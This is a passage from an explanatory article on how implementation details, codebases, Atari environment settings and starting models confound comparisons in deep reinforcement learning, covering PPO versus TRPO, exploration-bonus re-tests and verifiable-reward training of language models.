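None of these depends on PPO's clipped objective, so a programmer can add them to TRPO too, with small adaptations. Engstrom and colleagues did this, and also stripped them from PPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each average score on three of Gym's robots:

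| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, without the additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO, with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO, without the additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO, with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

The usual comparison is between the first and last rows, where PPO leads by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. On Walker2d, the additions add 557 points to PPO's score and 259 to TRPO's. The average, 408, is about 81% of PPO's lead. The same calculation gives about 84% on Hopper and more than 100% on Humanoid, where TRPO with the additions beats PPO.

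The Humanoid result warrants some caution because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of additions for TRPO but gave PPO only the standard one. This difference in tuning doesn't weaken the Walker2d and Hopper results, where PPO came out slightly ahead even though it favored TRPO.

To find out which additions mattered, the team tested PPO with all 16 combinations of the first four on Walker2d and Humanoid. Reward scaling, initialization and annealing each had a large effect, and the highest scores required all three. The team then removed the clipped objective and searched for the additions that worked best without it. This version scored about as well as standard PPO on Hopper and Humanoid, and 13% lower on Walker2d. The search selected learning rates at least five times smaller than standard PPO's, so small steps may have substituted for clipping.

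The additions also changed how PPO works. At the start of each update the old and new policies are identical, so *r* is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. That step can move the policy too far, depending on the learning rate and other details. In the experiments, *r* regularly went beyond the limits that clipping is meant to enforce. The average distance between successive policies stayed small, but it grew throughout training without the additions, whereas it peaked halfway through and then fell with them.

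### Which choices matter most?

*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) extended this work to more than 50 choices. The team, at Google, made every choice an option in a single program and trained over 250,000 agents on five Gym robots. It was impossible to try every combination, and agents learn almost nothing with most random combinations, so the team randomly varied one group of related choices at a time and kept the rest close to PPO's defaults.

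The policy's behavior before training was one of the most important choices, though papers rarely mention it. Agents learned faster when their first actions were small and nearly independent of what they observed. Shrinking the initial weights of the policy network's last layer achieves much of this, and that change alone raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. Observation normalization was crucial on every robot except Hopper. The learning rate and the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, also mattered a great deal.

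These results confirmed that small choices in the code can have large effects, but changed the list of which ones matter. Value clipping, one of the nine additions in PPO's code, made performance worse at every threshold. Learning rate annealing brought only small gains, except for a 15% gain on the four-legged Ant. The initialization scheme mattered little except in the policy's last layer. Rescaling the value network's targets helped greatly on two robots but hurt performance on Walker2d, where Engstrom and colleagues had seen a benefit from a similar step. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from value clipping, which they had switched off, in which case whether one detail helps can depend on another.

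PPO's objective also did better in this study than the earlier study would suggest. It beat five alternatives on four of the five robots and was among the best on the fifth. The two objectives that don't limit the change in policy did worse on every robot. But TRPO was not among the alternatives, and the default settings came from PPO, which may have favored its objective. The two studies are compatible if limiting the change in policy matters a lot but the choice between PPO's and TRPO's way of doing so matters much less.

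### The same method in different codebases

Most researchers don't take a method apart like this. They download someone's code for the baseline and assume that it represents the method. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, had already tested that assumption. They ran three versions of TRPO with the same hyperparameters, five times each, and got these average scores:

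| TRPO code | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |

OpenAI's version of TRPO was the best of the three on Hopper and the worst on HalfCheetah. PPO, also from OpenAI's code, scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah. It leads TRPO there by about 2,000 points when both methods come from OpenAI's codebase, which seems the fairer test, but by only 262 points against TRPO's original code, a gap within the margin of error.

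The same team showed that five runs can mislead. They trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like those of two different methods, and under a standard test, the probability of such a gap arising by chance was 0.0016. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one split shows that such a gap can occur, but not how often. Some differences in the table, such as the one between rllab and OpenAI on HalfCheetah, could also be luck, but rllab's deficit on Hopper is many times the margin of error.

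The problem persists even in mature software libraries. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared five popular implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games with matched hyperparameters. Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI Baselines beat the human reference score in half of their runs, while RLlib and Tianshou did so in less than 15%. Tianshou's developers traced its low scores to a misleading code example in their own repository. A lab that used Tianshou for its baseline could easily have copied the same example and reported a large gain over PPO.

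Hundal and colleagues also used a different version of the code to repeat an earlier study's experiments on how to set up DDPG, a method for continuous control. Two of the study's three conclusions changed: the largest network no longer beat a smaller one, and the scale of the rewards no longer mattered. The advice on batch size still held.

The three good versions of PPO were about equal overall but differed significantly in nine games. With 56 games and a 5% threshold, identical versions would show about three such differences by chance, so some of the nine may not be real. In Atlantis, however, OpenAI's version averaged 2.1 million points, while the other two averaged fewer than a million. This gap came from the Atari environment. OpenAI's version used an older copy that allowed longer episodes, while the others stopped at 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play. With the same limit, OpenAI's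 version scored about 850,000, and the differences in Double Dunk and Tennis also disappeared.

### The code between the agent and the game

An Atari agent doesn't usually deal with the game directly. Layers of software pass on its actions and prepare what it sees, and Castro examined how four of their options affect DQN:

- **Frame skip** repeats each chosen action for several frames, usually four. Atari games run at 60 frames per second, so the agent makes 15 decisions per second.
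- **Frame stacking** gives the agent its last few observations together, again usually four. A single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving.
- **Reduced action sets** remove redundant controls. The joystick and button allow 18 actions, but in Phoenix only eight of them differ. Most libraries remove the duplicates by default.
- **Ending an episode when a life is lost** makes each life a separate attempt.

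Castro trained DQN with different values of each option, using five runs per value, and found that every option could have a large effect on DQN's scores. The results are learning curves, with no average effect for each option, so they don't show which option matters most.

Other work suggests that the effect of frame skip depends heavily on the game. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) notes that a skip of 30 is disastrous in Breakout, where the player has to react to a fast ball. But in its own tests on Seaquest, one network scored 2,093 with a skip of 30 and 2,064 with a skip of 8. *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network* (2016) cites an earlier study in which the best skip for Seaquest was 180 frames, or one decision every three seconds.

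Such slow reactions can help because they make it easier to learn which decision led to a reward. A reward that arrives 180 frames after an action is 45 decisions away with a skip of 4, but only one decision away with a skip of 180. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) shows that this gain can outweigh the loss of fine control. When two methods use different frame skips, the difference in their scores may therefore come more from the skip than from the methods.

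Labs can also differ on these options unintentionally, because their software has different defaults. Castro found that ending an episode when a life is lost is off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium, but on in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3. The option can teach an agent to avoid dying, although Machado and colleagues report that it can also hurt performance. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) points out that DQN, Rainbow and IQN were trained with this option, and calls it unfair to compare them with agents that lack the extra information. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tested a related option, which signals the loss of a life to the agent without restarting the game, and concluded that scores with and without it are not comparable.

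The usual practice of letting each game run until it is over can distort a comparison. *AtariBench* (2026), which tests models that take images and text as input, found that a model's score under this rule depended strongly on whether the prompt led it to chase points or to stay alive. It stops every game after 30 seconds instead.

### Sticky actions

One option is meant to stop programs from scoring well by memorizing a sequence of button presses instead of learning to respond to the screen. Memorizing can work because the original Atari console had no source of randomness, so the same actions from the same start always lead to the same result. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with the Brute, a program that replays the best sequence it has found and occasionally tries a random change. In an earlier test, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of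 55 games.

Their remedy was sticky actions, where at every frame there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a memorized sequence requires 20 changes of action at exact moments, the chance that all 20 happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. An agent that watches the screen can correct for the delay.

Sticky actions cut the Brute's score on Asterix from 6,909 to 308, but DQN's only from 3,501 to 3,123. An older safeguard, starting each game with a random number of idle frames, is much weaker. Everything after the start remains predictable, so programs like the Brute still do well.

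Machado and colleagues intended sticky actions to affect only methods that rely on memorized action sequences, and they mostly do. However, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports slightly lower average scores with sticky actions for an agent that did not rely on memorized sequences. Part of the agent learns by predicting which action it took, and sticky actions make some of the recorded actions wrong.

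### Is a detail part of the method?

If TRPO with PPO's additions nearly matches PPO, it isn't obvious whether PPO is the better method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the view that "the implementation is part of the algorithm." Nobody can run an equation without choosing the initial weights and the scale of the inputs, and a user who downloads PPO gets all of these choices together. There is also evidence that the additions change how far PPO's policy moves, which makes them hard to dismiss as incidental. On this view, PPO did beat TRPO, and its developers deserve credit for the additions too.

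The opposing view is that implementation details other methods could also use should not count in one method's favor. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that researchers who compare methods in different codebases cannot tell whether an improvement comes from the method or its implementation. This matters most to people who want to build on the result. A researcher who believed that clipping explained PPO's lead might spend years refining clipping when better initialization would have helped more.

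Both views can be right because they concern different claims. The scores support the claim that PPO's released code beats the usual TRPO code on these robots, but not the claim that clipping is much better than TRPO's explicit limit. An implementation detail is a confound if the claim leaves it out and the baseline could have used it too. Researchers can add the detail to the baseline, as Engstrom and colleagues did, and measure how much of the lead remains.

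Some implementation details cannot be applied directly to the baseline. TRPO has no learning rate for its policy updates, so the team had to replace learning-rate annealing with a limit on policy change that varies during training. Rescaling the prediction targets, which fixed MBPO, is a clearer case because SAC has no learned model. Such a detail can reasonably count as part of the method if the method's developers describe it.

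Researchers differ on whether frame skip, an environment setting, belongs to the algorithm or the task. Machado and colleagues call the time scale on which an agent acts "an algorithmic choice", and *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network* goes further by letting the agent learn how long to repeat each action. Castro instead treats frame skip as part of how researchers define the task. A lab can reasonably choose its own frame skip if its claim is about the whole system, but not if it attributes the gain to a new learning rule. Every method in a comparison does need the same sticky-action setting, because that setting determines whether memorization can succeed.

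Readers can't separate a method's contribution to a gain from that of its implementation details unless the paper fully describes both, and many papers don't. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to computer security, and only 27 of them fully specified the environment. Anyone rebuilding the tests in the other 39 from the papers alone has to guess at part of the task.

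## What happened when exploration methods were tested under the same conditions?

Exploration research has combined most of the problems described so far. Labs introduced rival methods on different games, with different learning algorithms and additions to the code, and then compared the final scores. Some methods had up to 20 times as much training as others. In 2019 researchers at Google Brain and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, put several of these methods into one agent and trained them all for the same length of time. Most of the gains disappeared, except on the game that had become the field's standard test.

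### The exploration problem

An agent can learn from a reward only after it has found one. Many agents search by ε-greedy exploration, which means they usually take the action they rate highest but take a random one with a small probability, ε. This is enough in Space Invaders, where random shots soon hit something. It fails in games that give no reward until the player has done many things right.

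The best-known example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. To earn the first reward, the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy and climb one more ladder to a key (*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). Purely random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). DQN with ε-greedy exploration scored 0 after 200 million frames.

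The special status of Montezuma's Revenge goes back to a 2016 Google DeepMind paper, *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, by Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues. The paper sorted the Atari games by how hard they are to explore and put seven in the hardest group, where rewards are also rare: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture. With the paper's new method, an agent reached 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge within 50 million frames, compared with two rooms without it. Later researchers competed for higher scores on this game in particular.

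### Three ways to reward novelty

The DeepMind method and many of its successors add an exploration bonus to the game's own reward:

*r = e + β × i*

Here *e* is the reward from the environment, *i* is the bonus for reaching something unfamiliar, and *β* is the weight of the bonus. If *β* is too small, the bonus has no effect, and if it is too large, the agent seeks novelty and neglects the game. The methods differ mainly in how they calculate *i*.

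**Pseudo-counts.** In a small environment, a program can count how often the agent has visited each state and pay a smaller bonus for each further visit. This doesn't work on Atari because the exact same screen rarely appears twice. Bellemare and colleagues instead trained a model that estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. If *ρ* is the probability of a screen before the model trains on it and *ρ′* is the probability just afterward, then:

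*N = ρ × (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)*

*i = 1 / √N*

*N* is the pseudo-count. The formula comes from treating the two probabilities as real frequencies, *N/n* before the visit and *(N + 1)/(n + 1)* after it, and solving for *N*. If the probability rises from 3/99 to 4/100, the pseudo-count is 3 and the bonus is 0.58. A screen with a pseudo-count of 300 has a bonus of 0.058. The original model, CTS, predicts each pixel from its neighbors, and a later version uses a neural network called PixelCNN.

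**The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM).** Other bonuses reward the agent for reaching situations that it predicts badly. Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models*, had already added such a bonus to DQN and tested it on 14 Atari games that were hard for earlier methods. But some things stay unpredictable however often the agent sees them, so it may keep watching leaves moving in the wind or static on a television forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

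Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tried to avoid it by ignoring whatever the agent can't influence. One network turns each state *s* into a list of numbers, *φ(s)*, and learns to work out from two successive lists which action the agent took. Moving leaves are no help with that, so the network has no reason to represent them. Another network predicts the next list from the current list and the action. Leaving out a constant factor, the bonus is the squared error of that prediction:

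*i = ‖predicted φ(s′) − actual φ(s′)‖²*

where *s′* is the next state.

**Random Network Distillation (RND).** Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removed the need to predict the future at all. They created a network *f* with random weights and never trained it. A second network, *g*, learns to reproduce the output of *f* on the states that the agent visits. The bonus is its squared error:

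*i = ‖g(s′) − f(s′)‖²*

The error is small for states like those the agent has often seen and large for unfamiliar ones. Because *f* always gives the same output for the same input, random events in the game don't make the target itself unpredictable.

### Unequal conditions in the original papers

| | Pseudo-counts | ICM | RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year and lab | 2016, Google DeepMind | 2017, UC Berkeley | 2018, mostly OpenAI |
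| Tasks | Five hard Atari games, and 60 games in a second test | VizDoom (finding a goal in a 3D maze) and Super Mario Bros. | Six hard Atari games |
| Base agent | Double DQN, and A3C in the second test | A3C | PPO |
| Frames on Montezuma's Revenge | 100 million | None | 1.97 billion in most runs |
| Other techniques | Learning targets that include the rewards of the whole episode | A network with memory | Separate value estimates for rewards and bonuses, and bonuses that count past "game over" |

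DeepMind's agent with pseudo-counts averaged 3,439 points on Montezuma's Revenge. OpenAI's agent with RND averaged 8,152, above the human average of 4,753. But OpenAI's agent also had about 20 times as many frames and a different learning algorithm, so the change in exploration bonus may not account for the whole difference.

Experiments in the original papers show how much training settings matter. Burda and colleagues greatly improved RND's results by raising the discount factor for the game's rewards from 0.99 to 0.999, so that distant rewards counted for more. In the second test of pseudo-counts, with the same bonus and learning algorithm, the average score on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames was 142.5 if losing a life ended the training episode and 1,127 if it didn't.

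Burda and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They replaced RND's prediction task with predicting the next state, as ICM does, and left the rest of the code unchanged. The agent scored 400 on Montezuma's Revenge, well below the 2,497 that PPO reached with no bonus. In an instance of the noisy-TV problem, it kept moving between two rooms because sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether the next step would cross the boundary. This is good evidence of a weakness in next-state prediction bonuses, but weaker evidence of RND's overall advantage, because Burda and colleagues had chosen the rest of the setup through experiments with RND.

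### One agent for every bonus

*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) tested all three bonuses in Rainbow, with pseudo-counts in both versions. It compared them with ε-greedy exploration and with NoisyNets, which adds learned noise to the network's weights instead of adding a bonus to the reward. Every agent trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions, and every average came from five runs. The team kept Rainbow's own settings fixed and tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, as is usual in exploration research.

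They expanded this workshop paper into a longer study, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), which lists the final scores for every game. These are the seven hard ones:

| | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts (CTS) | ICM | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 5,199 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 |
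| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,246 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −6.5 | −35.9 | −1.8 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 19,422 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,470 | 1,684 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,555 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses clearly worked. But RND scored only 3% higher than pseudo-counts, a method two years older, and that gap is negligible with five runs on a game where scores vary so much. ICM was far behind both. The base agent made more difference than the choice between RND and pseudo-counts. After 100 million frames, pseudo-counts averaged 5,119 points when added to Rainbow, about 50% more than in DeepMind's original agent after the same amount of training.

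On the other six games, the bonuses no longer helped. Ali Taïga and colleagues judged them about equal to ε-greedy on five, and ε-greedy did better on Gravitar. "About equal" understates the gap on Private Eye, where pseudo-counts scored a fifth as much as ε-greedy, but scores on that game are very unstable. The PixelCNN version's average fell from 26,765 points after 100 million frames to 12,211 after 200 million, so five runs can't establish a ranking there.

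The workshop paper also covered four games that are easy to explore: Asterix, Beam Rider, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy on all of them except Seaquest, while RND and ICM roughly matched ε-greedy. A bonus can hurt performance in such games because it changes what the agent is trying to maximize. The team concluded that bonuses typically do hurt performance when exploration is easy.

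### What the longer study added

The 2021 version extended the comparison to all 60 games and softened that conclusion. Ali Taïga and colleagues found that, outside Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses helped on some games and hurt about as much on others. The gains also weren't mainly on the hard games, where they would be expected if the bonuses were sacrificing easy points for better exploration.

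Comparing final scores game by game gives similar results. RND beat ε-greedy on 25 of the 60 games, ICM on 22, and the CTS version of pseudo-counts on 18. Many of the differences are small, but a few are very large. In Chopper Command, RND scored 2,675 and ε-greedy scored 12,578. In Elevator Action, pseudo-counts scored 0 and ε-greedy scored 75,946. NoisyNets beat ε-greedy on 44 games but scored only 2,435 on Montezuma's Revenge. A lab that tested only on Montezuma's Revenge would have ranked NoisyNets last among the alternatives to ε-greedy, even though it was the best of them across the whole suite.

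Tuning on Montezuma's Revenge may have produced agents that explored too much in other games. To check, the team retuned pseudo-counts and RND on five other games, including Pong and Breakout. Pseudo-counts improved on the games used for tuning, and in Seaquest their lead over ε-greedy grew from 120% to 140%. Neither method improved on easy games outside that group. Retuning gave RND the same bonus weight as before, so a badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain its results on other games.

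Ali Taïga and colleagues also extended training to a billion frames on the hard games and a few easy ones. On the hard games, most scores leveled off or fell, and on Montezuma's Revenge only RND gained from the extra training. This is a weaker test than the others because they used settings from runs a fifth as long, and they expected tuning for the longer runs to improve the results.

### Did the bonuses fail, or did the baseline improve?

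The original papers and the re-test can both be right. RND's results with two base agents show how:

| | No bonus | With RND |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, PPO | 2,497 | 8,152 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, Rainbow | 780 | 5,199 |
| Venture, PPO | 0 | 1,859 |
| Venture, Rainbow | 1,592 | 1,555 |
| Private Eye, PPO | 105 | 8,666 |
| Private Eye, Rainbow | 26,039 | 19,422 |

The PPO scores come from OpenAI's paper and the Rainbow scores from the re-test, so the rows for different agents also differ in training length and in the additional techniques used with RND. Within each row, however, both scores come from the same lab. On Venture, RND raised PPO's score from zero to above the human average of 1,188. Rainbow exceeded that average without a bonus, in about a tenth of the frames, and adding RND did not improve its score. The bonus helped both agents only on Montezuma's Revenge.

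Bellemare and colleagues had called these games hard because DQN with ε-greedy exploration did badly on them. That label depends on the agent as well as the game, and Rainbow is a much stronger agent than DQN. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest one reason why Rainbow needs less help from exploration bonuses. It stores its experience and replays the most informative parts more often. If it finds a rare reward once by chance, it can learn from that event many times, whereas a weaker agent might need a bonus to bring it back to the same place. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing this form of replay from Rainbow.

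DeepMind had already found the same pattern in the 2016 paper's second test, which added pseudo-counts to A3C. The bonus raised the score from 0 to 749 in Enduro and from 47 to 5,476 in Kangaroo, two games that DeepMind had classed as easy to explore but on which plain A3C was stuck. But the bonus did not improve A3C overall. It cut the score in Up and Down from 34,363 to 8,706, and in a three-way comparison with DQN, plain A3C came first on 26 games and A3C with the bonus on 24.

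### How fair was the re-test?

Ali Taïga and colleagues tested the formula for RND's bonus, not OpenAI's whole method. They acknowledge in their workshop paper that they left out techniques "shown to be critical to the final performance of the algorithm", such as the separate handling of bonuses and game rewards. They also left out DeepMind's change to the learning targets, without which the original pseudo-count agent's performance had quickly deteriorated. These omissions make sense if the aim is to isolate the bonus, and the team argued that RND's techniques might help other bonuses too. But the comparison doesn't show whether a user should choose OpenAI's complete agent.

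Tuning was unequal, but it mostly favored the methods that disappointed. The team tried eight settings for the CTS version of pseudo-counts, 25 for the PixelCNN version and roughly 50 each for ICM and RND, but didn't tune ε-greedy or NoisyNets. Extra tuning therefore can't explain why ε-greedy kept up. NoisyNets may have had a different advantage, because Rainbow's fixed settings came from a paper that used NoisyNets for exploration.

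Marc Bellemare, one of the researchers who ran the comparison, had led the work on pseudo-counts, so the finding that newer bonuses were no better favored his work. The other main finding was unfavorable to it, since pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy on 41 of the 60 games. Readers can reasonably trust the results about bonuses in general more than the near tie between RND and pseudo-counts.

### Eight bonuses in one library

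A later comparison, *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024), shows how much the code for a bonus matters. It introduced a library of eight exploration bonuses and ran them all with the same PPO agent and PPO settings. Besides versions of the three bonuses above, the library includes RIDE, which rewards actions that greatly change the agent's situation, and E3B, which extends counting to states that never repeat exactly. Both measure novelty within the current episode.

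Yuan and colleagues compared their results with those in earlier papers. The DoorKey task is a small grid world where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal:

| Task | Bonus | Earlier result | *RLeXplore* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 16 × 16 grid (success rate) | RIDE | 25% | 12% |
| | ICM | 0% | 60% |
| | RND | 0% | 60% |
| 200 mazes (average reward) | E3B | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| | ICM | 2.5 | 5.9 |
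| | RND | 1.7 | 5.0 |

On both tasks, the bonus that had been the best of the three became the worst. The earlier and new results may differ in more than the bonus code, so the table can't show which change mattered. It does show that the published failures of ICM and RND on these tasks depended on the particular setups used.

Small choices in how a bonus was implemented had large effects. RND earned nothing in Super Mario Bros. unless the code rescaled the screen images by their running mean and variance. Almost every bonus failed without some rescaling of its output. None of the eight bonuses had the same best configuration in Super Mario Bros. and DoorKey. For RND, even the better way of setting the initial weights differed between the two.

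The library also provided new evidence on separate value estimates for bonuses and game rewards, one of the techniques missing from the 2019 re-test. On maze tasks, agents with separate estimates did better than agents that added the two kinds of reward together. Burda and colleagues, however, had found no such benefit on Montezuma's Revenge when both kinds of reward stopped at the end of an episode. They needed separate estimates mainly to let the bonuses continue past "game over", which helped the agent find more rooms.

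### High scores that need more than a bonus

The highest scores on Montezuma's Revenge depend on more than the novelty formula. Ali Taïga and colleagues cite about 400,000 points for Go-Explore, a 2019 method outside the bonus family. That is more than 70 times what any bonus reached in Rainbow, but published results on this game also differ in whether the agent could be reset to chosen positions and whether the game included any randomness. The single-demonstration method from 2018, for example, uses resets to start each practice episode from a selected point in a recording of successful play, which bypasses most of the exploration problem. RND's agent had to find its own way from the start of the game, so the two methods were tested on different problems.

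Never Give Up (NGU), one of the eight methods in *RLeXplore*, multiplies a pseudo-count bonus that resets each episode by a factor based on RND, which measures novelty over the whole of training. According to Yuan and colleagues, NGU was the first method to score in Pitfall! without demonstrations or hand-crafted features. Every method in the 2019 re-test had failed in that game.

Researchers still introduce new bonuses with their own tests. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a bonus like RND's affects an agent only after it reaches a new state, and proposes a method that makes untried actions look promising in advance. It demonstrates the advantage in a setting designed to test how much of an environment the agent covers, and also reports results on classic control problems and Atari. These tests are a sensible way to show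 that the mechanism works, but the re-test of RND is a reason to wait for results with other base agents.

### Where bonuses help

Exploration bonuses help most clearly on tasks where the base agent would otherwise find no reward. Yuan and colleagues tested them on two versions of the same maze game. When the agent trained on a single difficult maze, it never reached the goal without a bonus, but it did with several of the bonuses. When it trained on 200 different mazes, it succeeded about half the time without a bonus, because some mazes put the goal near the start, and the bonuses did not significantly improve its results.

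*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) found a similar split between agents on a single task. In a grid world where the agent must remember a cue, three kinds of memory network stayed at chance level without a bonus and reached the maximum score with one. Two other kinds did better than chance without the bonus and gained much less from it. A lab that tested the bonus only with one of the first three networks would report a large gain, while a lab that used one of the other two might conclude that the bonus was useless.

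The best bonus depends partly on whether the environment stays the same between episodes. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rooms are identical in every episode, so it makes sense to track novelty over the whole of training. If the layout changes each time, a memory of past episodes doesn't show which parts of the current layout the agent has already searched. When Yuan and colleagues trained agents on randomly chosen levels of Super Mario Bros., the two best single bonuses were E3B and RIDE, which track novelty within an episode, and the best combination was E3B with RIDE. These agents received no reward from the game, so the experiment tested how far they explored, not how well a bonus works alongside a task reward. The pattern may not hold generally, since RIDE had a 12% success rate on DoorKey, where the layout also varies.

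## Does the same problem affect reinforcement learning for language models?

RND's exploration bonus helped PPO in games where it did nothing for Rainbow, so its value depended on the agent it was added to. The starting point may matter even more in reinforcement learning for language models, where training begins with a model already trained on an enormous amount of text. Studies since 2025 have found that the starting model, the wording of the prompt and the program that checks the answers can account for much of the gain a paper credits to its training method.

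### Training on answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's answers automatically. A typical training step works like this:

1. The model receives a question, such as a competition math problem, and writes several answers to it.
2. A program called the checker finds the final result in each answer and compares it with the known solution. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.
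3. The training algorithm makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, divides these differences by the group's standard deviation and then clips the updates as PPO does.

Researchers usually report the percentage of test questions that the trained model answers correctly in one attempt. Much of the evidence comes from the math tests MATH-500 (500 problems), AMC 2023 (40 problems), and the yearly AIME competition (30 problems).

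A model can solve a problem and still score 0 if it writes the answer outside the part of the output that the checker reads. Training may then raise its score just by teaching it the expected format. A different prompt might do the same without any training, and another starting model might already use that format.

### Random rewards that raised scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much of a gain depends on the reward being right. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model with 7 billion parameters that many RLVR papers use, and changed only the rule for giving rewards. Before training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500. After 300 training steps, it had gained:

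| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer, also one the model had often given | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A coin-toss reward contains no information about mathematics, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. A lab that tested a new reward only on this model could report a 20-point improvement even if the reward were useless.

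The team repeated the experiment with other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the flawed rewards, but models from the Llama and OLMo families mostly showed little change or got worse. Shao and colleagues also tried two methods that other groups had proposed, one that trains on the model's majority answers to the test questions and one that trains on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen models but often brought no gain on the others. The choice of starting model can thus have the same effect as a home suite, since a method can look good on the model its developers chose and fail on others.

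One explanation is that training increased Qwen2.5-Math's existing tendency to reason by writing Python code, which it cannot run. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. After training with flawed rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more.

In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to clipping. Suppose the model writes a certain word with probability 0.85. With PPO's typical clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 times the old probability, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, but beyond a limit, clipping cancels the pushes that lead further away and keeps those that lead back. This word's probability can fall below 0.68 but can't exceed 1.02, so clipping can only help push it up. For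 a word with probability 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the probability can cross either one, so the effects roughly cancel. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write, which raises scores only if those habits are good.

### Had the model seen the test questions?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer another explanation. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test released in 2025, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem, and Qwen answered only 2.0% correctly. Qwen's training data evidently included many of the older questions, often with solutions.

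Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found the same contrast when they showed models 80% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 58.0% of the MATH-500 problems correctly and none of the AIME 2025 problems. Qwen models had no consistent advantage at completing questions from a factual quiz, so they aren't simply better at guessing how a text continues. The developers of Qwen2.5-Math have acknowledged possible contamination from the MATH data set, according to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025).

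Wu and colleagues tested whether memorization explains the gains from random rewards by generating new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen, while random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain. The team concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came from memorized answers, not mathematical strength.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The new problems are long calculations with decimal answers, a narrower kind of task than MATH-500, and the team replaced the usual 0-or-1 reward with one that gives credit for being close. Random rewards could have failed because of these differences as well as the newness of the problems. The AIME 2025 results in *Spurious Rewards* are better evidence because the models, training and rewards were the same as before. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, while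 the others changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. But AIME 2025 is also harder than MATH-500, so these results don't settle the matter either.

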